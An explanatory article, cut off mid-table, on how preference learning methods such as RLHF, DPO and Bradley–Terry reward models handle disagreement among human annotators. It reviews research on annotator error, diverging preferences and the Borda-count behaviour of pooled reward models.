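# Clustering, personalisation and voting in preference learning, and whether they treat disagreement as noise

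## How do models learn from human preferences, and where can disagreement be lost?

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. This makes it fluent but doesn't teach it which of many possible answers people would want. Developers teach it that later, through preference learning. They show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and adjust the model to produce more answers of the preferred kind. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) say this approach is appealing because people are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at spelling it out in rules. The best-known form of preference learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

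People who compare the same two answers often choose differently. Every step of training handles this disagreement in some way, whether or not its designers considered it.

### From preference pairs to a policy

The basic unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two answers, and a record of which one an annotator (the person comparing them) preferred. For example, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic holds about 170,000 dialogues with an automated assistant, each ending in two candidate replies and a label for the one the annotator preferred.

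Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual pipeline. Developers begin by fine-tuning the language model on good examples of the task. They then sample pairs of answers from it, collect annotators' choices, and train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. The reward model is often a copy of the same network with one extra layer that outputs a number. In the last phase a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy, the language model that will produce the answers, towards higher scores. The objective is

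$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here x is the prompt, y an answer, r the score and π the policy. The reference model, π_ref, is the fine-tuned model before this phase. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards text that the reward model scores unreliably, or settle on a single high-scoring answer.

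### The Bradley–Terry model

Annotators supply choices, while the policy needs scores. Most developers bridge the gap with the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. To fit the scores, developers minimise the negative log-likelihood of the recorded choices,

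$$L = -\sum \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where y_w is the answer that the annotator preferred and y_l the one that the annotator rejected. The loss is large wherever the rejected answer has the higher score.

The standard derivation assumes that every answer has one fixed score and that chance enters when the annotator chooses between answers. On each comparison, the annotator perceives each answer's score plus a random disturbance ε, and picks the answer with the larger sum. The annotator therefore picks A over B whenever ε_B − ε_A is smaller than r(A) − r(B). If the disturbances are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, their difference follows a logistic curve, and the probability of picking A is exactly σ(r(A) − r(B)).

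The scores in this derivation are the same for every annotator, so only a random disturbance can explain why an annotator picks the lower-scoring answer. Halpern and colleagues observe that this makes annotators interchangeable and treats their conflicting choices as noisy observations of a common truth.

### Training without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers can skip the reward model altogether. For any reward r, the policy that maximises the objective above has a known form:

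$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the score, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to one. Solving for the score gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Nobody can cheaply compute Z(x), which sums over every possible answer. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels from the difference on which the Bradley–Terry model depends. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

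$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones at each training step, most strongly where the policy has the order wrong. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with much simpler implementation and more stable training. However, DPO still uses the Bradley–Terry model, so it still relies on a single shared scale.

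### One pair, five annotators

Suppose five annotators compare answers A and B to one prompt, and three choose A while two choose B. This split can be lost at four points before the policy is finished.

**The majority label.** Developers may take a majority vote of the five annotators' choices before training and keep only the winner, here A. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments do this. The vote discards the soft label, which is the share of annotators who chose A (0.6 for this pair), so a 3–2 pair looks the same as a 5–0 pair. When the only record is that A beat B, the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores widens, so this pair alone would push the predicted probability that A is preferred towards 1.

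Outside researchers often can't see where annotators disagreed. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, point out that major public preference datasets contain either one annotator's choice per pair or a single consensus label. HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated answers, at first included only the annotators' mean scores, and a later update added the individual ratings. Using one annotator per pair loses somewhat less information about disagreement than taking a vote. If annotators were split 60–40 in the same way on many similar pairs, about two labels in five would still favour the less popular kind of answer, and a model fitted to all the labels could learn that proportion.

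If the developers keep all five choices, the loss for this pair is −3 log σ(d) − 2 log σ(−d), where d is A's score minus B's. The loss is lowest when σ(d) = 0.6, which makes d equal to log 1.5, or about 0.41. The gap preserves the proportion who chose A, at least when the reward model is free to score each answer separately, but it holds no information about individual people. A gap of 0.41 fits five people who would each choose A 60% of the time just as well as it fits three who would always choose A and two who would always choose B. The first group shows within-person inconsistency, which is variation in one person's answers to the same question. The second shows persistent disagreement, which would remain if the developers asked everyone again.

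Sorting annotators into clusters could keep the three who chose A apart from the two who chose B, provided that the cluster boundary falls between them. But these methods usually group people by demographic traits or by their choices over many pairs, so the boundary may fall elsewhere for this pair. Suppose one of the annotators who chose B agrees with the three who chose A on most other prompts and joins their cluster. That cluster's reward model now fits three choices of A and one of B, so the reward gap grows to log 3, about 1.10, and the predicted chance of choosing A rises to 75%. The model still treats the choice of B as a random departure from a reward scale shared by all four members.

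Training a policy can also erase a split that the reward model has captured perfectly. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) consider a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer. An accurate reward model scores that answer slightly higher, so a policy that simply maximises the score gives it every time. The KL penalty makes this effect less extreme but doesn't generally restore the original proportion. For the 3–2 pair, the best policy's odds of producing A rather than B are the reference model's odds multiplied by 1.5 to the power 1/β. The table shows how often the policy would then produce A, counting only the occasions on which it produces A or B.

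| β | Reference model equally likely to produce A or B | Reference model nine times as likely to produce B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 86% |

Rafailov and colleagues used a β of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. At 0.1, if the reference model gives two responses equal probability and three of five people prefer one of them, the trained model will almost always choose that one over the other. DPO gives the same result when it trains on all five choices, because its loss has the same optimum.

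The right-hand column shows a separate distortion, caused by the reference model, not the annotators. Xiao and colleagues prove that the policy is guaranteed to reproduce the reward model's proportions only when β is 1 and the reference model assigns every answer the same probability, which no real language model does. They also sampled pairs of answers from two open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that the reference model's preference within a pair tended to be close to 0 or 1. They suspect that length is responsible, since the probability of a text shrinks with every word. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the minority's answer almost disappears.

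Whether this last loss is a fault depends on the question. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a model should know about a misconception that half of all people believe, but nobody wants the model to assert it in half of its answers. By contrast, Xiao and colleagues describe a restaurant chain that consults a model about adding a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish, and needs to know whether its customers divide 90 to 10 or 20 to 80.

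### Clustering, personalisation and voting

Three families of methods depart from the ordinary pipeline to deal with conflicting preferences. Clustering methods sort annotators into groups and fit a reward model or a policy to each group, so everyone in a group shares the same scores.

Personalisation methods give each person their own reward function. They often do this by adding a user embedding, a list of numbers that represents one person's preferences, to a shared model. Hardly anyone supplies enough comparisons to train a whole model, so these methods have to estimate the embedding from a handful of choices.

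Voting methods use an explicit rule to reach one result meant to serve everybody. The rule may be a simple majority on each pair of answers, or a tally over many answers such as the Borda count, which scores each answer by adding up how many others each voter ranks below it.

### The criticism and its two charges

In *FGD-Align*, a paper from the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI-26), Pan, Yu and colleagues criticise earlier work that models the diversity of preferences through clustering, personalisation or voting. They write that "these methods often treat disagreement as noise or force it into discrete groups". Their own method converts graded judgements into soft labels.

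The sentence doesn't name a particular method or include a citation. The same review of earlier work describes perspectivist researchers as treating disagreement as a useful signal, so the criticism doesn't cover all earlier work. The paper's experiments compare FGD-Align with DPO variants and voting rules, but not with clustered or personalised reward models, so they don't test its claim about those two families.

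Pan and colleagues also argue that the DPO loss implicitly treats every recorded preference as certain, which is too strong a claim about the formula. Given all five choices on the 3–2 pair, the loss is lowest where the implied chance of preferring A is 60%. The certainty comes from training on the majority label instead, as the paper's DPO baselines did.

The sentence makes two criticisms that need separate answers. The first is that methods treat disagreement as noise, which depends on what happens to a dissenting choice and whether the trained model retains anything of it. The second is that they force disagreement into discrete groups, which is a problem for people who fit no group well, such as an annotator who sides with one camp on tone and the other on length. Fixing one problem can worsen the other, because adding clusters leaves fewer dissenting choices inside each but separates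 more people who differ only slightly.

Halpern and colleagues come close to saying that the ordinary pipeline, with its single reward model, treats disagreement as noise. They present clustering and personalisation as ways of representing the differences that this pipeline suppresses. The contested part of the criticism is therefore the claim that clustering and personalisation also treat disagreement as noise.

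### Two meanings of "noise"

In everyday talk about data, noise means error that should be removed, such as a choice made by an annotator who misread the instructions or clicked the wrong button. Xu and colleagues distinguish such errors from human label variation, a term used in the field for legitimate disagreement that comes from ambiguous tasks and differing points of view.

Statisticians also use "noise" for any variation that a model leaves unexplained. The random term in the Bradley–Terry derivation is noise in this sense, and it can include values and tastes as well as misclicks. Economists who study choice have known for decades that the random term can contain real differences between people. Wise and Hausman (1978) proposed a choice model that explicitly allows tastes to vary from person to person by letting its random components be correlated.

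A majority label deletes the two choices of B from the 3–2 pair, as if they were errors. A reward model fitted to all five choices doesn't explain those two either, but they limit the gap between the two scores to 0.41, and anyone with access to the scores can calculate from it that 60% of the choices were for A. The complaint that a method treats disagreement as noise can therefore mean that the method discards dissenting choices, or only that it doesn't record who made them and why.

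## How much disagreement between annotators is error?

A vote that removes dissenting choices makes the data more accurate if most of those choices are mistakes, but if most come from people who want different things, it removes accurate information about what those people want. Researchers were arguing over whether mistakes or real differences are more common long before preference learning, mainly about tasks such as labelling images and sentences.

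### The case for a single true label

In 1979 Dawid and Skene published what became a standard statistical model of raters who make mistakes. They assume that every item has one true label, which nobody observes, and that each rater has a characteristic pattern of errors. They describe this pattern by the probability that the rater reports each label, given each possible true label. They also assume that raters err independently.

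Nobody knows the true labels or the raters' error rates, so the procedure estimates each from the other. It begins with a guess, such as the majority label for each item, and estimates each rater's error rates by counting how often they disagree with it. It then uses those error rates to recalculate the probability of each label, giving more weight to reliable raters, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing much.

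Suppose three raters check an X-ray for a fracture. One is right 90% of the time and the other two are right 60% of the time. The reliable rater reports a fracture and the others report none, so a majority vote would record no fracture. If half of the X-rayed bones are fractured, the odds of a fracture are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 1. The model therefore puts the probability of a fracture at 80%, which supports the opposite of the majority's conclusion.

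This reasoning suits factual tasks, because the bone is either broken or not. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) give object recognition and digit classification as tasks where it is reasonable to assume a single shared truth. Some preference pairs also have a right answer, such as two answers to an arithmetic problem when only one is correct.

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) applies a related method to preferences. It assumes that most people's choices are noisy reports of one true reward, and it weights each person by estimated reliability. The experiments used simulated crowds that compared the movements of simulated robots. The crowd members' error rates were mostly between 15% and 40%, close to the 12–37% an earlier study found in people. Robots trained on the weighted labels usually outperformed those trained on majority labels.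 But the simulation used a known reward function, so any choice that contradicted it was a mistake by definition.

Real preference data has no such reference, so *RLTHF*, a 2025 paper on cheaper human feedback, used a reward model as a substitute. The paper trained the reward model on all the human labels and then reversed every label that it contradicted, which was 25% of the labels in Anthropic's dialogue dataset and 20% in a dataset of summaries. DPO training on the altered labels raised the model's score from 51.0 to 55.7 on the dialogues and from 59.4 to 60.2 on the summaries. The paper infers that the reversals corrected more labels than they spoiled. However, a reward model fitted to everyone's choices also contradicts people who consistently hold a minority preference, so their choices may have been reversed along with the misclicks.

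### The case for legitimate variation

Aroyo and Welty challenged the idea of a single truth in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), and later researchers cite the article for the view that disagreement can reflect ambiguity and interpretation. Barbara Plank introduced the term "human label variation" in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), where she argues that discarding the variation loses useful information.

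Annotators disagree even in natural language inference, a task that looks factual, in which they decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports that when an earlier project collected 100 annotations for each of about 3,000 items, disagreement remained on most of them. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) let annotators choose several labels at once, and 83% of responses still contained only one, so most annotators gave a clear answer even though their answers differed.

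Xu and colleagues argue that better annotator training, clearer guidelines and better interfaces can reduce errors but can't remove legitimate variation. They go further than Plank and call for preserving variation as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*), even where it doesn't improve a model's performance. This is a claim about what datasets should contain, and how much of the disagreement in preference data is legitimate remains an empirical question.

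### How often preferences diverge

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined two datasets in which several people judged each preference pair. They count a pair as diverging if its annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them reported a significant preference, rather than a slight one or a tie.

In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. They chose an answer or a tie and recorded whether their preference was slight or significant. By this definition, 39% of the pairs diverge.

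HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs of answers. Three to five annotators rated the helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point gap between an annotator's two ratings as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. Annotators diverge on 24% of the pairs. Zhang and colleagues included the pairs with high disagreement that the original release had left out.

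Strong conflict is less common. Annotators significantly preferred opposite answers on 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

The paper also reports Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. As *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) explains, Cohen's version calculates p_e from how often each annotator uses each label. If two annotators agree on 70% of pairs and each chooses the first answer half the time, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.4. If each chooses the first answer 80% of the time, chance agreement rises to 68%, and the same 70% gives a kappa of only 0.06.

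Zhang and colleagues use a weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale. In MultiPref, opposite significant preferences are four steps apart, so they count sixteen times as much as a one-step difference. Agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. However, kappa doesn't identify the cause of the disagreement, because careless annotators and annotators with firm but opposing tastes can produce the same value.

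### Ten causes of divergence

To find out why annotators diverged, Zhang and colleagues sorted diverging pairs by ten causes.

| Cause | What differs between the answers or judgements | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Each answer follows a different valid reading of the prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Use of paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
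| Aesthetic taste | Style, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Expertise expected of the reader | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Handling of a possibly harmful request | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the assistant claims to be unable to do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two refusals | Manner of refusing | 20% | 0% |
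| Errors | False statements or broken output in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators compared a 356-word answer with a 53-word one. How often each cause appears also depends on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from a dataset about harmful requests, which may explain why safety and refusals matter there but hardly appear in HelpSteer2.

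Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual tastes rather than annotators' errors, because factors such as style and unclear prompts influence over 75% of it. Xu and colleagues restate this as a finding that fewer than 25% of disagreements are purely annotation error.

The ten causes can't support that estimate, because none of them covers annotators' mistakes. The row for errors concerns faults in the answers, so it includes cases where an annotator mistakenly overlooked a false statement as well as cases where an annotator noticed it and thought it trivial. Researchers also can't tell from the answers whether an annotator misread the prompt or clicked the wrong button. If a misclick caused the disagreement on the necklace question, a researcher looking at the two answers could still attribute it to their length.

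The percentages are also uncertain. They add up to about 160% in each dataset, so many pairs have more than one cause, and nothing shows which one changed an annotator's choice. Zhang and colleagues developed the categories on 100 pairs from each dataset, then three of them coded 50 more from each to test their agreement. With samples this small, a figure of 24% could be off by 8 to 12 points by chance.

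The three coders agreed moderately. Their kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure used here to count partial overlap as well, was 0.68 and 0.62. But researchers can agree with each other and still miss the annotators' reasons. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) compared causes drawn from annotators' own explanations with causes linguists assigned to the same items, and alpha was only 0.30.

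### Asking the same person twice

Neither dataset shows whether an annotator would make the same choice again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, includes a small test of this. Participants compared two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. After three days, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases (68%). The rate was 74% for preferences that had been strong and 59% for slight ones, but the sample is too small to be confident of that difference.

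A rate of 68% implies a lot of within-person inconsistency. If we ignore ties and assume that a person picks their usual favourite with probability q each time, the chance of making the same choice twice is q² + (1−q)², which equals 0.68 when q is 0.8. Four annotators with identical tastes who each pick the shared favourite 80% of the time would still split on 59% of pairs, because they would all agree on only 0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴, or 41%.

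That is more than the 39% of pairs on which annotators diverged in MultiPref. The comparison is rough, because MultiPref's figure excludes splits between slight preferences and the two studies used different kinds of pairs. It still shows that frequent splits are weak evidence of lasting differences between people, though not that inconsistency caused the splits in MultiPref.

Studies of other tasks have compared people's agreement with themselves and their agreement with others, and the results vary:

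- *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) had people rate images again after five months. The correlation between one person's two sets of ratings was 0.788, compared with 0.673 between different people. Much of the variation between people could therefore be inconsistency, but some difference remained.
- In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rated 250 texts for subjectivity a second time. Their new scores correlated at 0.678, which was closer than either annotator's new scores came to their own old ones. Their scores changed most on the texts where they had first disagreed most, so much of the original disagreement didn't last.
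- *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked annotators how similar two texts were. Individuals were highly consistent when they saw a pair again in reverse order, even though agreement between annotators was modest, with an alpha of 0.37 for overall similarity. This pattern points to persistent disagreement.

Inconsistent answers may not express a preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on survey research from the 1960s, which found that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. The paper distinguishes these people from those who form a preference on the spot. Someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, which a reward model can reasonably learn from.

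Ghafouri and colleagues also analysed two datasets of human feedback, PRISM and PluriHarms. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These figures measure how much the results depend on which annotators are kept, not what share of the labels are wrong.

Consistency is also a limited test, because annotators can disagree persistently without having different values. One annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each would repeat their own answers if asked again, but clearer instructions might end their disagreement.

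### Separating mistakes from valid answers

Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried to separate error from genuine disagreement by asking annotators to review their own reasons. Four annotators labelled 500 natural language inference items and wrote a sentence explaining each label, which produced 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, the same four judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, without knowing who had written it. A label counted as an error if every annotator who had given it rejected their own explanation.

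One item paired the statement that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents with the claim that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator said the claim followed from the statement, another said it contradicted the statement, and two said it did neither. On review, the first two rejected their own explanations and the other two stood by theirs. Two of the three labels were therefore errors, although two other annotators still accepted the argument for a contradiction.

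Across the dataset, annotators upheld 89% of their own explanations. The 500 items initially had 878 different labels between them, of which 129 (15%) turned out to be errors, and 38% of the items had at least one error. Removing the errors raised alpha from 0.35 to 0.50, so mistakes explained part of the disagreement, but much of it remained. Keeping only explanations that most of the other annotators accepted raised alpha to 0.69, but this is effectively another majority vote and could remove a valid minority reading.

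These rates don't transfer directly to preference data. Weber-Genzel and colleagues drew their items from a collection that earlier annotators had disagreed about, and a judgement about the logical relation between sentences is easier to defend than a preference for short answers. Self-review is also an imperfect test, because the annotators saw one another's explanations, which may have changed their minds. People can also accept choices they never made. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators failed to notice when experimenters had swapped their recorded preferences.

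The definition of an error also affects where errors seem to come from. Chew and colleagues reanalysed the same data and first counted every departure from the consensus label as an error, which assumes one truth for everyone. Error rates then varied more between items than between annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's scale), which suggests that some sentences were hard to label. They then counted only labels that annotators later rejected themselves, which assumes a separate truth for each person. The pattern reversed, with standard deviations of 0.05 between items and 1.19 between annotators, though the second estimate is rough because there were only four annotators.

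### When several answers are acceptable

Annotators can also disagree without error or serious conflict when they find both answers acceptable but have to choose one. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed the forced choice by asking 20 Malaysian participants whether each of three AI answers to a prompt about local life was acceptable. Three participants judged each of the 107 prompts. In 70% of the resulting 321 sets of judgements, the participant accepted more than one answer.

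On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by two or more of the three participants. Training on a single winner would discard the other accepted answers. The paper opens with the question of when Malaysia became independent. Someone could reasonably answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

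Chua and colleagues argue that such cases reflect different cultural and historical perspectives, but the 79% figure is weak evidence for this. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw, and if each had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence. On a prompt about workplace solidarity with Gaza, all three participants accepted an answer giving practical advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations. Participants didn't rank the answers they accepted, so we can't tell from the study how many would have disagreed in an ordinary preference pair.

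## What does a single reward model learn when people disagree?

Whatever the cause of a disagreement, a reward model fitted to everyone's choices gives each answer one score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that these scores rank answers by Borda count, which can conflict with a ranking by how much people value each answer on average.

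### Hidden context

The proof concerns what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, meaning anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. In their example, a company trains an assistant that helps American students apply to college. It asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content. The reward model doesn't receive income as an input, so it gives the grant information a low score. This makes the assistant slightly better for most students and much worse for those who need the grant.

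The formal model gives each answer a utility u(a, z), which is how much an annotator values answer a in hidden context z. The annotator picks the answer with the higher utility, or chooses at random if the utilities are equal. The context can include the annotator's identity, the instructions they were following, or a passing lapse of attention, so it covers both persistent disagreement between annotators and inconsistency in one annotator's choices. A reward model that doesn't have access to z can learn only from p(a, b), the overall probability that an annotator picks a over b.

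The theorem assumes a fixed, finite set of answers, with every pair equally likely to be compared. It also assumes that the developers have unlimited data and that the reward model can give each answer any score.

### From the loss to the Borda count

The Bradley–Terry loss is at its minimum when no small change to any score would reduce it. Setting the slope for each score to zero gives one equation per answer:

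$$\sum_{b} \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) \;=\; \sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

The left side adds up the reward model's predicted chances that a beats each answer, and the right side adds up the actual chances. Both sides include a comparison of a with itself, counted as one half. Dividing the right side by the number of answers gives a's Borda count in the form Siththaranjan and colleagues use, which is the average probability that a wins a comparison.

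Raising an answer's score r(a) raises its predicted chance of beating each other answer, so an answer with a higher score always has a higher total of predicted wins. At the minimum of the loss, each answer's predicted total equals its actual total, so the answer with the higher score also has the higher Borda count. The reward model can still be wrong about individual pairs, as long as each answer's total is right.

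The Borda count differs from average utility because it replaces each person's utilities with ranks. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that an answer's Borda count is the average, across contexts, of the share of answers it outranks, with ties counted as half. If two students both rank the answer with the grant information first, they contribute equally to its Borda count, even if one would lose a college place without the information and the other finds it mildly interesting.

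### Sixty per cent against forty

Suppose that 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B by 2 units of utility, and the other 40% prefer B by 4 units. Suppose also that each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, so people in the first group choose A 88% of the time and people in the second choose B 98% of the time. The pooled chance of choosing A is

$$0.6\,\sigma(2) + 0.4\,\sigma(-4) \;\approx\; 0.6 \times 0.881 + 0.4 \times 0.018 \;\approx\; 0.536$$

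A single reward model reproduces this proportion by giving A a reward that is log(0.536/0.464), or about 0.14, higher than B's. But the average difference in utility is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4, which favours B.

The minority can't change this result by preferring B more strongly. If they preferred B by 40 units instead of 4, average utility would favour B by 14.8 units, but the pooled chance of choosing A would fall only to 0.528, because the minority already chose B almost every time. Strength of preference affects the pooled model only by making people's choices more consistent. If the minority still preferred B by 4 units but the majority preferred A by 1 unit instead of 2, the majority would choose A only 73% of the time. The pooled chance would drop to 0.446 and the model would rank B first.

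As with the 3–2 pair, training a policy enlarges the majority's advantage. At a β of 0.1, a policy that was equally likely to produce either answer before training would produce A about 81% of the time afterward.

No other analysis of the same anonymous choices could reliably avoid the error. A pooled chance of 0.536 would also arise if everyone preferred A by 0.14 units, in which case average utility would favour A. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that any algorithm that learns a single ranking from anonymous comparisons will rank average utilities wrongly for some population, even with unlimited data.

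The theorem shows that pooled scores aren't average utilities, but whether they should be is debatable. Averaging assumes that one person's units of utility can be compared with another's, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### How a third answer can reverse the order

With two answers, the Borda count gives a higher score to the one that people choose more often. With three or more, it can rank an answer below another that people choose less often when comparing the two. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' counterexample, people have the following utilities and always choose the answer they value more.

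| Answer | 60% of people | 30% of people | 10% of people | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

A has the highest average utility, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the others. But B has the highest Borda count, because 90% of people prefer B to C and only 60% prefer A to C. If annotators had never seen C, the reward model would have ranked A first.

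This happens because one scale can't fit all three proportions. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if 60% of people prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C, then 93% should prefer A to C, but only 60% do. The best-fitting scores are a compromise, and they predict that only about 46% of people would choose A over B. A single reward model can therefore be wrong about how people split on a pair, even when it is trained on every annotator's choice.

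An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, list this among the known defects of the Borda count that preference learning inherits. Another is that adding near-copies of an answer can change which answer wins. They also cite Dai and Fleisig's caution against applying voting theory too directly. An election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce an enormous range of related answers, and the model changes while developers are still collecting data.

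The theorem's assumption about sampling also matters, because developers usually draw answers from a language model, so some kinds of answer appear in far more comparisons than others. Each answer's total then gives more weight to the answers it was compared with most often. In the example above, A would rank first if annotators hardly ever saw C. The ranking a real reward model learns can therefore depend on which answers developers happened to sample, as well as on what people want.

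### When pooling works, and when it finds a compromise nobody wants

Siththaranjan and colleagues also find that pooled scores do rank answers by average utility when disagreement behaves like ordinary random noise. This holds when people's departures from the average are independent from one answer to the next and have the same spread for every answer. The departures can follow a normal or a uniform distribution.

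Lasting tastes often won't meet this condition. Someone who dislikes long answers will value all of them less than people do on average, so that person's departures from the average aren't independent. Some answers also divide people more than others, so the spread isn't the same for every answer.

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, simulated two annotators, one who liked iced coffee and one who liked hot coffee. The annotators compared cups at random temperatures, and the dataset didn't record who made each choice. A model trained on the pooled choices learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator liked. A likely reason is that both preferred it to coffee at the far end of the scale from their favourite, so it won many comparisons.

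The same thing happened with text. Dumoulin and colleagues trained one small language model on sentences of up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) and another on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens, then used them as simulated annotators. A third model, trained on a mixture of their preferences, produced medium-length sentences much more often than either of the first two.

A control experiment used a single simulated annotator who liked both short and long sentences but not medium ones. The model trained on that annotator's choices learned to produce both lengths and avoid medium ones. So the reward scale could represent two separate favourites, and the compromise arose because training treated two people's choices as one person's.

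### Tests with real annotators

These results don't show how reward models judge answers they have never seen. Zhang and colleagues tested this with MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the two datasets in which they had measured diverging preferences. They trained reward models based on the open language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct and evaluated them on 500 held-out examples from each dataset. For each method, they trained one version on majority labels and another on every annotator's label.

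Besides Bradley–Terry models, they trained regression models on HelpSteer2 to predict an answer's helpfulness rating from 1 to 5. They then measured how strongly each model favoured the answer it scored higher. For Bradley–Terry models, this is the predicted probability that people prefer that answer, which can't fall below 50%. For regression models, it is the gap between the two predicted ratings.

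They compared these figures across several kinds of answer pair. On agreed pairs, no annotator rejected the majority's choice. On tied pairs, most annotators rated the answers as equally good. On divided pairs, annotators' preferences diverged, and on strongly divided pairs, annotators significantly preferred opposite answers.

The regression model trained on majority labels predicted an average gap between the two answers' scores of 1.57 points on pairs where annotators agreed, 1.22 on divided pairs, 1.34 on strongly divided pairs and 0.86 on tied pairs. The gap on strongly divided pairs was about 85% as large as on agreed pairs. Zhang and colleagues report that the Bradley–Terry models, even after training on all labels, also favoured one answer about as strongly on divided pairs as on agreed ones.

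They also tested whether a small gap could identify strongly divided pairs. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair from the comparison group. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Reward model | Training labels | Average strength on agreed pairs | Average strength on tied pairs | AUROC for finding divided pairs |
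|---|---|---|---|---|
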